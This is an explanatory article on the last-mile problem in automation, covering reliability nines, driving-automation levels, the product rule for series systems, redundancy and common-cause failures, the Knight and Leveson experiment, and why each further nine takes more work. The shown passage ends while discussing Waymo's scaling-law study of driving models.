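# The last-mile problem in automation: compounding reliability and the slow arrival of full autonomy

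## What is the last-mile problem in automation?

The last-mile problem in automation is the disproportionate time and cost of the final gains in reliability that a system needs to run without people. Developers often get a system to work nine times in ten fairly quickly, and then spend years on the remaining failures. Self-driving cars are the usual example. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. Waymo (2026), the company that grew out of it, now reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver, all within limits that the company sets. Kevin Kelly's *The March of Nines*, in The Technium, puts the cost so far at about $25 billion.

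A demonstration has to succeed only once, on a route and at a time its makers choose, in weather that suits them, and with someone close enough to step in. A product that works unattended has to cope with whatever conditions arise. A robot that folds nine shirts in ten correctly would make an impressive video, but in a laundry that handles a thousand shirts a day, it would fail on a hundred of them, and the laundry would still have to employ someone to deal with those.

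### Where the phrase comes from

"Last mile" began as a telecommunications term for the final stretch of a network, the wire from the local exchange to the customer's house. Each of these links serves a single household, whereas thousands of customers share a trunk cable. The final links are therefore the most numerous part of the network and the most expensive to upgrade, and they usually limit the customer's connection speed. Transport planners and delivery firms borrowed the term for the short leg between the station or depot and the front door, which is awkward largely because it also has to reach each household separately.

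The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri were early in applying the term "last mile" to automation. They had spent nearly two years studying crowdwork, in which software hands out small paid tasks to people online, when Gray described their findings in the Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015). In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) defined the last mile as the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do. The paradox is that closing the gap in one place tends to open it in another. For example, social media created a need for automated moderation, but the software fell short and created work for human moderators.

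One of Gray and Suri's cases shows how small the gap can look. In 2016 Uber began checking drivers' selfies against the photographs it had on file. If a driver had shaved off his beard the night before, the software might fail to match the pictures and suspend his account. It would then send both pictures to a worker, who could be on another continent and had limited time to decide whether they showed the same man. By their figures, these human checks decided one in every hundred US pickups, or roughly 13,000 a day.

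Some economists now reject the phrase "last mile" because it suggests that automation will eventually be complete. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) models the human work of evaluating, auditing and handling exceptions as a lasting input to production, whereas the standard view treats it as a temporary step towards complete automation.

Engineers tend to use the term more narrowly. They take a fixed job, such as driving a taxi in Phoenix, and ask how long it takes to get from a system that mostly works to one reliable enough to run without human help. This last mile can end for one job while it continues for another, whereas Gray and Suri's may never end, since people keep thinking of new things to automate. The engineers' sense is the one that bears on how soon full autonomy will arrive.

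### Nines and their units

Engineers count reliability in nines. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as from 99% success to 99.9%. The table shows the effect of each nine, first for a service meant to run continuously and then for a car that makes two trips a day.

| Success rate | Failure rate | Downtime per year, if always on | Time between failures, at two trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
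| 90% | 1 in 10 | 37 days | 5 days |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 3.7 days | 7 weeks |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 16 months |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes | 14 years |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 minutes | 137 years |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 1,370 years |

Percentages make later improvements in reliability look small. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, and going from 99.99% to 99.999% adds less than a hundredth of one, but each step removes 90% of the remaining failures. Kelly's essay takes its title, the "march of nines", from a common expression in high technology for this climb. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has applied the expression to self-driving cars.

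A success rate is also meaningless without a unit. A car that is "99.9% reliable" and makes two ten-mile trips a day fails about once every sixteen months if the figure is per trip, but about once every seven weeks if it is per mile. If the figure is per decision, and the car makes a hundred decisions a mile, it fails about once a trip on average. The kind of failure matters as much. A car may fail by hesitating at a junction, scraping a bollard or killing someone, and these happen at very different rates. A usable failure rate therefore needs a defined kind of failure and a unit of use, such as a task, step, hour or mile.

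### How reliable is a human driver?

The obvious yardstick for a self-driving car is the human driver it replaces. In *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death every 91 million miles. Writers on automation have for years quoted a round figure of one death per 100 million miles, which is still about right.

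Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports NHTSA's estimate of 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. That rate looks better than a full-year rate would, because the early months of a year tend to be safer. The quarterly rates in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* climbed from 0.99 to 1.17 during 2014 and also rose through 2015 and 2016. The fair comparison is with the first half of 2025, when the rate was 1.05.

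A human driver's number of nines depends on the unit of driving and on what counts as a failure. If failure means a death, the average driver has about eight nines per mile. The chance of a death is one in 9 million per ten-mile trip, one in 3 million per hour at 30 miles an hour, and about one in 7,600 per year of 12,000 miles, which is not quite four nines. If failure means a crash that injures someone, The Technium gives a rate of about one per million miles, or six nines.

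In 2022 Alyssa Vance, who had worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, estimated how reliable each driving decision would have to be. Vance assumed one death per 100 million miles and 100 decisions per mile, so one decision in 10 billion ends in a death, a reliability of ten nines. One research group's text-generating models had reached about 99.997%, which Vance judged to be short by roughly five orders of magnitude. Vance concluded that researchers grade machine learning on its average performance, while a car has to match people in the worst case.

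Vance offered the estimate as a rough one and listed some of its weak points: whether to count drunk drivers, which country's roads to use, and how often a really bad decision is fatal. The figure of a hundred decisions per mile is also a guess; ten would remove a nine and a thousand would add one. The weakest point is probably how often bad decisions are fatal. Drivers brake late and misjudge gaps all the time, but other people's reactions, wide lanes and crumple zones keep nearly all of these errors from killing anyone. The ten-nines figure includes the effect of these protections and counts only fatal errors. The text model's 99.997% included no such protection, so part of the gap between the two numbers comes from counting different things.

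It also matters which human drivers a machine is compared with. The NHTSA average includes drunk and reckless drivers. Potter notes that 11,904 of the 39,254 deaths in 2024, about three in ten, involved a driver over the alcohol limit. Sober, careful drivers do better than the average, so a machine that only equals it may be a worse driver than many of its passengers.

### Who is responsible when the system fails: the levels of driving automation

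A car with a human at the wheel does not need eight nines of reliability on its own, because the human makes up the shortfall. SAE International, an engineering association, sets out the standard scale of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its six levels, from 0 to 5, differ in what the person and the system are each supposed to do.

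At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with emergency braking as a backup. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both at once, but it cannot recognize or respond to some events on the road, so the driver has to watch throughout and intervene without being prompted. Level 3 lets the driver stop watching, but the driver must take over when the system requests it.

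At Level 4, the system does all of the driving without a human driver, within stated limits of place and conditions that engineers call the operational design domain. If something fails, or if the car is about to leave that domain, the system brings the car to a safe stop whether or not anyone responds. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

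Level 5 is Level 4 without the limits. The car can go anywhere in its region, in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, though it may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm, as a person would. Nobody sells such a car. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, and Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* points out that they differ from Level 5 in scope, since a Waymo already does all the driving inside its domain. Those limits affected service in May 2026, when Waymo's cars met flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio and the company suspended or restricted some operations while it worked on the problem.

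The levels describe the roles that the designer intended and are not a score. The manufacturer assigns the level. A Level 2 system that drives for a month without needing help is still Level 2, because its design depends on someone watching. A higher level is also not always harder to build. SAE International observes that airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers, and that a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is harder to build.

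Tesla has declared its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, to be Level 4 within its own robotaxi fleet in Texas, according to the Chinese motoring column 驾驶美学 (2026) in *特斯拉获L4级自动驾驶认证，技术真的达到标准了吗？*. The driving software in its customers' cars, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still Level 2, and the driver has to monitor it at all times.

The step from Level 2 to Level 4 matters most for the last-mile problem. A Level 2 car that needs rescuing once in a thousand trips is still pleasant to own, because the owner is there to take over. Without someone to take over, the same failure rate means a stranded passenger or a crash somewhere in the fleet every day. Waymo argues that this step is too big to make by improving a driver-assistance system. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the company calling that route a "false summit", on the ground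 that a system cannot learn from supervised miles what it learns from driving with no human backup. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with Tesla, which is taking that route, but it also has a lot of experience running cars without drivers.

People can still be involved even at Level 4. The SAE scale allows for a remote assistant, who advises a driverless car, without driving it, when it encounters a situation it cannot handle.

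### Four claims in one argument

People who expect full automation to come slowly, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, usually combine four claims that rest on different kinds of support. The claim that reliability multiplies is arithmetic, and it holds wherever its assumptions do. The claim that reliability is hard to prove is statistical. The other two, about the effort needed for each additional nine of reliability and the need for people, generalize from experience, and a new technique or business model could overturn either.

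1. Reliability multiplies across parts. If a job needs every one of its steps to succeed, and the steps fail independently, then ten steps at 99% each leave the whole job at about 90%.
2. Each further nine is costly. Removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures takes at least as much work as removing the previous nine-tenths did, because the failures that survive are rarer and less alike.
3. High reliability is hard to prove. The rarer a failure is, the more miles or tasks a developer has to log before its absence means anything.
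4. The remaining failures need people. As long as a system fails now and then, somebody has to watch for the failures or clear up after them, and their wages eat into what the automation was supposed to save.

None of the four gives a date. Predicting one also requires knowing how fast the failure rate is falling. Adding a nine of reliability, which means cutting the failure rate tenfold, takes a little over three years if the rate halves every year and ten months if it halves every three months.

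## Why does reliability fall as parts and steps are added?

Reliability multiplies in what engineers call a series system, which works only if every part works. The parts may be components of a machine or steps in a job. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, about 990 get through the first step. The second step ruins 1% of those and leaves about 980, the third leaves about 970, and after the tenth about 904 are still intact.

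Each step multiplies the number of surviving runs by its own success rate, so the reliability of the whole is the product of the reliabilities of the parts:

R = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

Here R is the chance that the whole system works, n is the number of parts, and p1 to pn are the chances that each part works. If all the parts are equally reliable, the formula shortens to R = p^n.

| Success rate of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
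|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

A job ten times as long needs about one more nine of reliability at every step to keep the same overall success rate. When each of 100 steps fails once in 100 tries, a run has one failure on average, but some runs have two or three, which leaves 36.6% of runs with none.

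### How reliable each part has to be

Designers usually start with a target reliability, R, for the whole system. If the system has n equally reliable parts, each needs a reliability of p = R^(1/n). For a job of 100 steps to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.99% of the time, or fail about once in 10,000 tries. Dividing the failure rate allowed for the whole job (1 in 100) by the number of steps (100) gives nearly the same answer, as long as the allowed failure rate is small.

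Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 works 5% of the time. Air forces then accepted that piloted aircraft would abort 5% of their missions. Carhart pointed out that the same failure rate in nuclear missiles would lose 5% of the warheads, because nobody can recover a warhead from a missile that fails. Even a 5% failure rate requires components that fail only 1% of the time if the missile has five of them, and 0.1% of the time if it has 50.

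The German V-2 rocket had about 30,000 parts. By Carhart's count, two of the first 18 launches succeeded. Engineers then made some 62,000 changes and fired about 3,000 rockets in development, testing and training, and the V-2 eventually worked 75 to 80% of the time in combat. If every part had been essential, a 75% success rate would have required the average part to fail only about once in 100,000 firings. The failures were hard to learn from because a rocket that fails usually destroys the evidence. When American crews fired 68 captured V-2s after the war, 36 failed, and investigators established the cause in only six cases.

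### Who worked out the rule?

Engineers often call the product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on Germany's V-1 flying bomb. Historians of the field disagree about how much credit he should share with the mathematician Erich Pieruschka.

Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, credit Lusser alone. They describe him as a mathematician whom Wernher von Braun's group called in as a consultant after the first ten V-1s had failed. Parts of this are wrong. The Museum of Flight's *Fieseler Fi 103 V1* identifies the V-1 as a Fieseler aircraft that the German air force used, while von Braun's team built the V-2 for the army. Lusser was an aircraft designer, and The American Spectator's *Lusser’s Law* credits him with the Messerschmitt 109 fighter. He did work at von Braun's centre in the 1950s, as head of reliability at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama.

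Other accounts of the discovery differ. Kopp (1996), in *System Reliability and Metrics of Reliability*, places it in V-2 testing. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* places Lusser on the V-1 test programme in 1941 and mentions Pieruschka only for separate studies of how to fund reliability work. Rausand and Haugen (2020), in *History of Risk Assessment*, credit both men, so Rausand's later book gives Pieruschka more credit than his earlier one.

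The most detailed account comes from a textbook footnote on the website Technocrazed, which cites Igor Bazovsky's 1961 book on reliability. The design team first assumed that the missile would be as reliable as its weakest component. That proved too optimistic, so they tried the average of the components' reliabilities, which was worse. Pieruschka then helped them formulate the product rule. For three parts with reliabilities of 90%, 95% and 99%, the weakest-link rule gives 90% for the whole, the average gives 94.7%, and the product rule gives 84.6%.

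Bazovsky wrote closest to the events, and his account supports crediting Pieruschka with helping to derive the rule named after Lusser. Multiplying the probabilities of independent events was already standard in the eighteenth century, and the missile engineers applied it to machines.

The weakest-link idea persisted after the war. *Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977) recalls that engineers who thought of electronics as a chain saw little point in making some links much stronger than others. Under the product rule, that is a mistake, because improving any part improves the whole. In the three-part example, improving the best part from 99% to 100% raises the whole from 84.6% to 85.5%, and improving the worst part from 90% to 91% raises it to 85.6%. The weakest part usually deserves attention first only because it has more failures to remove, and they may be cheaper to remove.

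### Adding spares

Multiplication can also work in the designer's favour. If a system has several copies of a part and needs only one of them, it fails only when all the copies fail. A copy that works with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If the copies fail independently, all k of them fail together with probability (1 − p)^k, so the reliability of the group is:

R = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In parallel redundancy, a system has two or more copies of a part and works as long as one of them does. Carhart gave the example of a guidance system that works 75% of the time. Two of them both fail only one time in 16, so the pair works about 94% of the time without any improvement to the guidance system itself. With better parts, redundancy reduces failures by a larger factor. Two copies of a part that works 99% of the time give 99.99%, and three give 99.9999%.

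The benefit of spares depends on where they are placed. A chain of 100 parts, each 99% reliable, works 36.6% of the time. Two complete chains side by side raise that to only about 60%, because each chain is likely to contain a fault somewhere. Duplicating each part separately raises it to 99% with the same total number of parts as two chains. However, the system then has to detect each failure and switch to the spare. Carhart's calculation assumed a reliable switch, but a switch is another part in series and can also fail.

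Redundancy is an easy way to add nines if the copies fail independently, as the formula assumes, but often they do not.

### When the spares fail together

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several parts, copies or vehicles fail together. Kopp describes a disk array that could survive the loss of a drive but had only one fan and one power supply, so the failure of either could take down every drive at once. The P-38, an American fighter of the Second World War, had two engines but only one generator. If the engine with the generator failed, the pilot could turn its propeller blades edge-on to the wind and head home on the other engine, but the electrical propeller control then ran off the battery. When the battery went flat, the blades turned back, the propeller began to windmill and the aircraft crashed. A number of pilots died before the manufacturer put a generator on each engine.

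Sometimes the shared cause of failure is outside the machine. PTC's *Product Rule*, part of a software manual, gives the example of two equally strong items that are jolted equally hard in transport. A jolt hard enough to break one will probably break both.

A small shared failure rate is enough to cancel most of the benefit of a spare. Suppose a driverless car has two braking computers, each of which fails on one trip in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each computer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a voltage spike, that disables both on one trip in 1,000. Each computer also fails independently on 0.9% of trips, and these failures coincide on only about one trip in 12,000. In total, both computers fail on about one trip in 925, roughly eleven times as often as if all failures were independent. The shared cause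 accounts for more than nine-tenths of these double failures.

A third computer would make coincidental failures very rare but would hardly improve overall reliability, because the spike would still disable all three computers on one trip in 1,000. That rate would be the same with ten computers. Once a shared cause produces most of the failures, gaining another nine of reliability requires addressing that cause.

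### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Software is the extreme case, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Kopp gives the example of Ariane 5, a European rocket lost on its first flight in 1996. It had redundant flight computers, and investigators found no hardware fault. The fault was in software that its developers had reused from Ariane 4, and a spare computer running the same code doesn't protect against a software fault.

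In the 1970s, engineers proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This assumes that teams who work separately make different mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the assumption needs checking because design mistakes may not be independent, even though hardware parts that wear out can fail independently.

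The best-known check is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia, who wrote nine programs, and at the University of California, Irvine, who wrote 18. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

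Six of the programs never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst succeeded on 99%. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 127 such tests. Knight and Leveson calculated a z-score of 100.51, meaning that the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one. A z-score of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

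Multiplying failure rates can greatly underestimate how often two programs fail together. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 of the million tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936. If their failures had been independent, a system that needed only one of them to be right would have failed about 0.3 times. In fact, version 20 failed all 323 tests that version 8 failed, so the pair would have been no more reliable than version 8 alone.

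The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that testing removes the idiosyncratic mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged. If testing does leave the common mistakes, those are the ones most likely to make a spare fail too.

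Redundancy would still have helped in this experiment. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts, at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have been wrong on about 37 of the million tests, on average, whereas a single program failed on about 700. Majority voting would therefore have cut failures about nineteenfold, a gain of a little more than one nine. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have given a wrong answer about once in a million tests, a gain of nearly three nines.

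Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result. It came from one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. When supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. That hypothesis matters here because the redundancy formula assumes it is true. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

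The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again. These versions are not necessarily independent. Programs from a single model all come from the same training, so they may share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did.

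### When errors multiply and when they do not

The product rule for a series system rests on three assumptions, and ordinary life breaks each of them.

Multiplying the reliabilities of all the steps in a job assumes that every step is necessary. A cook who forgets the parsley can still serve a good dinner, and counting optional steps like this as essential makes a job look more fragile than it is. Economists assume that every task is essential in the O-ring model of production, where one botched task can ruin the whole product.

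Multiplying the success rates of the steps treats every error as final. By that calculation, someone who hits the wrong key once in 100 keystrokes has about two chances in a billion of typing a 2,000-character email without a mistake. People often send clean emails anyway, because they notice typos and fix them. When a person or a program can detect an error and try again, the calculation should use only the rate of errors that go uncorrected.

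Multiplying the reliabilities of parts in series assumes that the parts fail independently. A power cut stops the oven, the lights and the broadband together, so somebody who needs all three loses one evening, whereas three separate faults could have spoiled three. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* warns that formulas assuming independence are too optimistic for components on the same power supply. That is right for spares, because one power cut can disable them all, but for parts in series the product is too pessimistic.

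Even if failures aren't independent, the reliability of the individual steps limits the reliability of the whole. Ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time will all succeed in between 90% and 99% of runs. The figure is 90% if no two failures ever occur in the same run, and 99% if they always occur together. In the second case, the system is exactly as reliable as its weakest part, as the German designers first guessed. For 100 steps at 99%, the limits are 0% and 99%, a range too wide to be much use. The product rule's 36.6% falls within it, but confirming that figure requires information about how the failures are related.

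A delivery robot shows how far off the product rule can be. Suppose each round has 100 steps, and the robot never fails in dry weather but fails at 2% of steps in the wet. If half of its rounds are wet, the average step is 99% reliable, and the product rule predicts that 36.6% of rounds will succeed. The true figure is about 57%, because all of the dry rounds succeed and so do 13% of the wet ones. The robot's hazard rate, its chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, starts at 1% and falls to about 0.24% by the hundredth step, because most rounds still going by then are dry.

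The product is always exact if each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Measuring those chances requires watching the system at work, as researchers now do with AI agents on long tasks. They can't be derived from an average success rate for steps measured in isolation. Engineers can use the formula to set a target of one failure in 10,000 for each of 100 steps, but not to estimate the work needed to reach it, which depends on what the remaining failures are like.

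## Why does each further nine take so much work?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, estimates that every nine takes the same amount of work. He explained this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel had asked why self-driving took ten years to get from impressive demonstrations to cars on the road. Karpathy replied that the demonstrations go back to 1986, when a truck drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University, and that the job was still not finished. In about 2014 he rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, which drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

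Karpathy says that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, the team achieved two or three nines, and he expected more to follow. He thinks the gap between demonstration and product is especially large in jobs where failure does great harm, such as driving. He includes serious software because a single mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers.

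This is a loose rule of thumb from someone with unusually good experience. Karpathy gave no unit for his nines, wasn't sure whether the team had gained two or three, and had no measure of work. If Tesla's fleet and computing power were growing in those years, equal time per nine would not mean equal work per nine. Still, the way failures are distributed gives good reason to doubt that later nines take less work.

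### A worked example of the long tail

A hypothetical driverless shuttle fails on one trip in ten. It has 1,010 faults, each either a design flaw or a situation the designers did not plan for. Ten common faults cause 90% of the failures, so each causes a failure on about one trip in 111. The other thousand faults, known as the long tail, are rare and together cause the remaining 10% of failures, so each causes a failure on one trip in 100,000.

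| Improvement | Faults to fix | Trips needed to meet those faults |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 10 | about 325 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 900 | about 230,000 |

Suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks. Ten common faults cause nine-tenths of those failures, and a thousand equally rare faults cause the rest. Fixing the ten common faults cuts the failure rate to 1%, but cutting it to 0.1% means fixing 900 of the rare ones. If each fix takes one engineer a week, the first improvement takes ten weeks and the second takes about 17 years.

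The engineers also have to find the faults, which takes exposure, meaning use of the system in which a fault could appear. One shuttle making 20 trips a day would encounter all ten common faults in about 16 days, but it would need 32 years to encounter 900 of the thousand rare ones. Each rare fault appears once in 100,000 trips on average, but some recur before others have appeared at all, so about 370 of the thousand would still not have appeared after 100,000 trips. Encountering all of them would take about 750,000 trips on average.

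A fleet of a thousand shuttles would encounter the 900 rare faults in less than two weeks, but the engineers would still have to fix all 900.

In the example, going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes only 90 more fixes, because there are just a thousand faults and all of them are equally rare. Real roads probably have even rarer events, in which case the work needed for the next nine depends on how many faults there are at each level of rarity.

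Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* analyzes the case in which faults are spread evenly across orders of magnitude of failure rate. As many faults cause a failure between once in 100 and once in 1,000 trips as between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000, and so on. Each nine then takes the same number of fixes, as in Karpathy's rule, but ten times as many trips as the one before.

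They also derived a limit that holds for any distribution of faults. If a fault causes failures at a rate λ, the chance that it stays hidden through an amount of use t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that much use is therefore λe^(−λt). Common faults contribute little by then, because the engineers have almost certainly found them, and very rare faults contribute little because they hardly ever cause a failure. The contribution is largest for faults with a rate of exactly 1/t, where it equals 1/(e × t). A system that started with N faults then has an expected failure rate of at most:

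failure rate after use t ≤ N / (e × t)

After 100,000 trips, the shuttle's actual failure rate equals the limit of 0.37%, because the rare faults occur at the worst possible rate for that amount of use. Ten times as much use lowers the limit tenfold.

Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, that fixing one fault doesn't affect the others, and that the system is always used in the same way. If a fault has to cause five failures before anyone can diagnose it, the limit is five times higher. If the system enters a new kind of use, such as a robotaxi company's first snowy city, the faults specific to that use have not yet had a chance to cause failures, so the failure rate jumps and the process starts again for those faults. The limit also holds only if the number of faults is finite. In the extreme case of infinitely many faults, each infinitely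 rare, fixing them would never lower the failure rate.

### Evidence from software

Software engineers have measured long tails for decades. Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known study in 1984. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), Adams analysed design errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980 and estimated how often each would cause trouble.

*Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) reports that Adams's data showed the same pattern in every major IBM product. Some errors caused a failure every 18 months of use, others less than once in 5,000 years, and more than half less than once in 1,500 years. A developer could remove over 60% of the errors and reduce the failure rate by less than 3%. IBM could know about such rare errors only because it had so many customers. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running time turns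 up about once a year among 5,000 machines.

Adams concluded that customers should install fixes for the few common faults early and otherwise mostly wait until a problem occurs. A fix for a rare fault prevents very few failures and can introduce a new fault.

The same figures imply that the other 40% of errors caused more than 97% of the failures. Removing those errors would have cut the failure rate more than thirtyfold, a gain of about one and a half nines. The developer would still have had to fix the remaining 60%, most of which appeared less than once in 1,500 years.

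Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used a statistical model to estimate the average time to the next failure of a military-style command and control system as testers found and fixed its faults.

| Failures so far | Total running time on test | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
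| 120 | 56,485 | 896 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time rose nearly twelvefold, while the time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. At that pace, a full nine would take about 80 times as much testing. Littlewood and Strigini call this a law of diminishing returns. The table is only one example, but they report seeing the same pattern consistently in their other work. Their explanation, which the shuttle illustrates, is that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less.

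If the testers made one fix after each failure, the table also supports Karpathy. The forty fixes after the 40th failure made the time to the next failure 1.7 times as long, and the next forty made it 1.8 times as long. The same proportional improvement kept taking about the same number of fixes, and only the testing time needed to find each fault kept rising.

However, the number of fixes can be a poor guide to progress. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a major commercial system. Nearly all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then hardly ever failed in use. The testers may have tested those modules thoroughly and removed their faults, while testing other modules less. A long list of repairs may therefore mean that a developer has looked in the right places, or only that it has looked hard in some places.

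Costs may rise even more steeply for large online services. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, says that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one. That cost includes spare machines and the customer-facing features that engineers don't build while they work on reliability. The chapter bases the figure on experience and gives no data on how often costs rise this fast. The figure is also about keeping a service available, which depends heavily on redundancy, so it may not apply to a self-driving car that misjudges a cyclist.

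### Falling, constant and rising work per nine

Each further nine could take less work than the one before, the same amount or more. The table below compares these three cases over five nines, counting the work for the first nine as one unit.

| Work for each new nine | Work for the fifth nine | Total for five nines |
|---|---|---|
| Half the previous one | 0.06 | 1.9 |
| The same as the previous one | 1 | 5 |
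| Twice the previous one | 16 | 31 |
| Ten times the previous one | 10,000 | 11,111 |

The work needed for each further nine could fall if early effort goes into tools that make later fixes easier, such as a good simulator, or if one change removes many related faults. Under Karpathy's rule, each nine takes the same amount of work. The work rises with each nine according to Google's warning, and in the shuttle example it rises between the first improvement and the second.

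Constant work per nine sounds discouraging, but it means that failures fall exponentially as effort accumulates:

F = F0 × 10^(−E/w)

F0 is the failure rate at the start, E is the total effort since then, and w is the effort each nine takes. The formula doesn't include time, because the pace depends on how fast the developer adds effort. By contrast, Rodney Brooks's rule of thumb is that each nine takes a decade.

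Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or about half a nine a year. At that pace, a team with constant effort gains three nines in six years and six in twelve. If the team instead doubles its effort every year, it gains the first three nines in under three years and the next three in less than one more. Karpathy's rule is therefore compatible with both slow and very fast progress. It predicts slow progress only if effort grows little, which is doubtful in a field where spending on computing has grown so quickly.

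If each nine takes ten times as much work as the last, the failure rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to total effort. A developer that doubles its total effort every year therefore only halves its failure rate each year, and gains a nine in a little over three years. If its yearly effort stays the same, each nine takes about ten times as long as the last, and progress soon seems to stop.

Both curves can apply to the same project. If faults are spread evenly across levels of rarity, each nine takes the same number of fixes as the last but ten times the exposure. A start-up with 20 cars will run short of exposure first. A company with a million cars on the road is more likely to run short of people who can diagnose and fix the faults. Both companies also need further testing to show that their systems have reached the target.

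### Can a learned system fix many rare cases at once?

The shuttle's engineers fixed faults one at a time, but driving systems increasingly learn from examples. Training on more examples can improve a system's handling of thousands of situations at once, including some that nobody has listed. If that works well enough, the number of rare faults will stop mattering and each further nine could take less work.

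Patel suggested to Karpathy that putting AI into a new job might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. He reasoned that much of the decade of work on self-driving went into basic perception and into enough common sense to handle something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Large models trained on text and images now come with a good deal of both. Karpathy was not fully convinced. He agreed that the models generalize more than a purpose-built driving system does, but he pointed out that they still made many mistakes and had gaps, and he doubted how much of this ability came without further work. He did accept that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical.

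The best public evidence on how driving models improve comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict how the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a vehicle would move over the next 11 seconds. The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human drivers. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and some took more than a hundred times as much computing to train as others.

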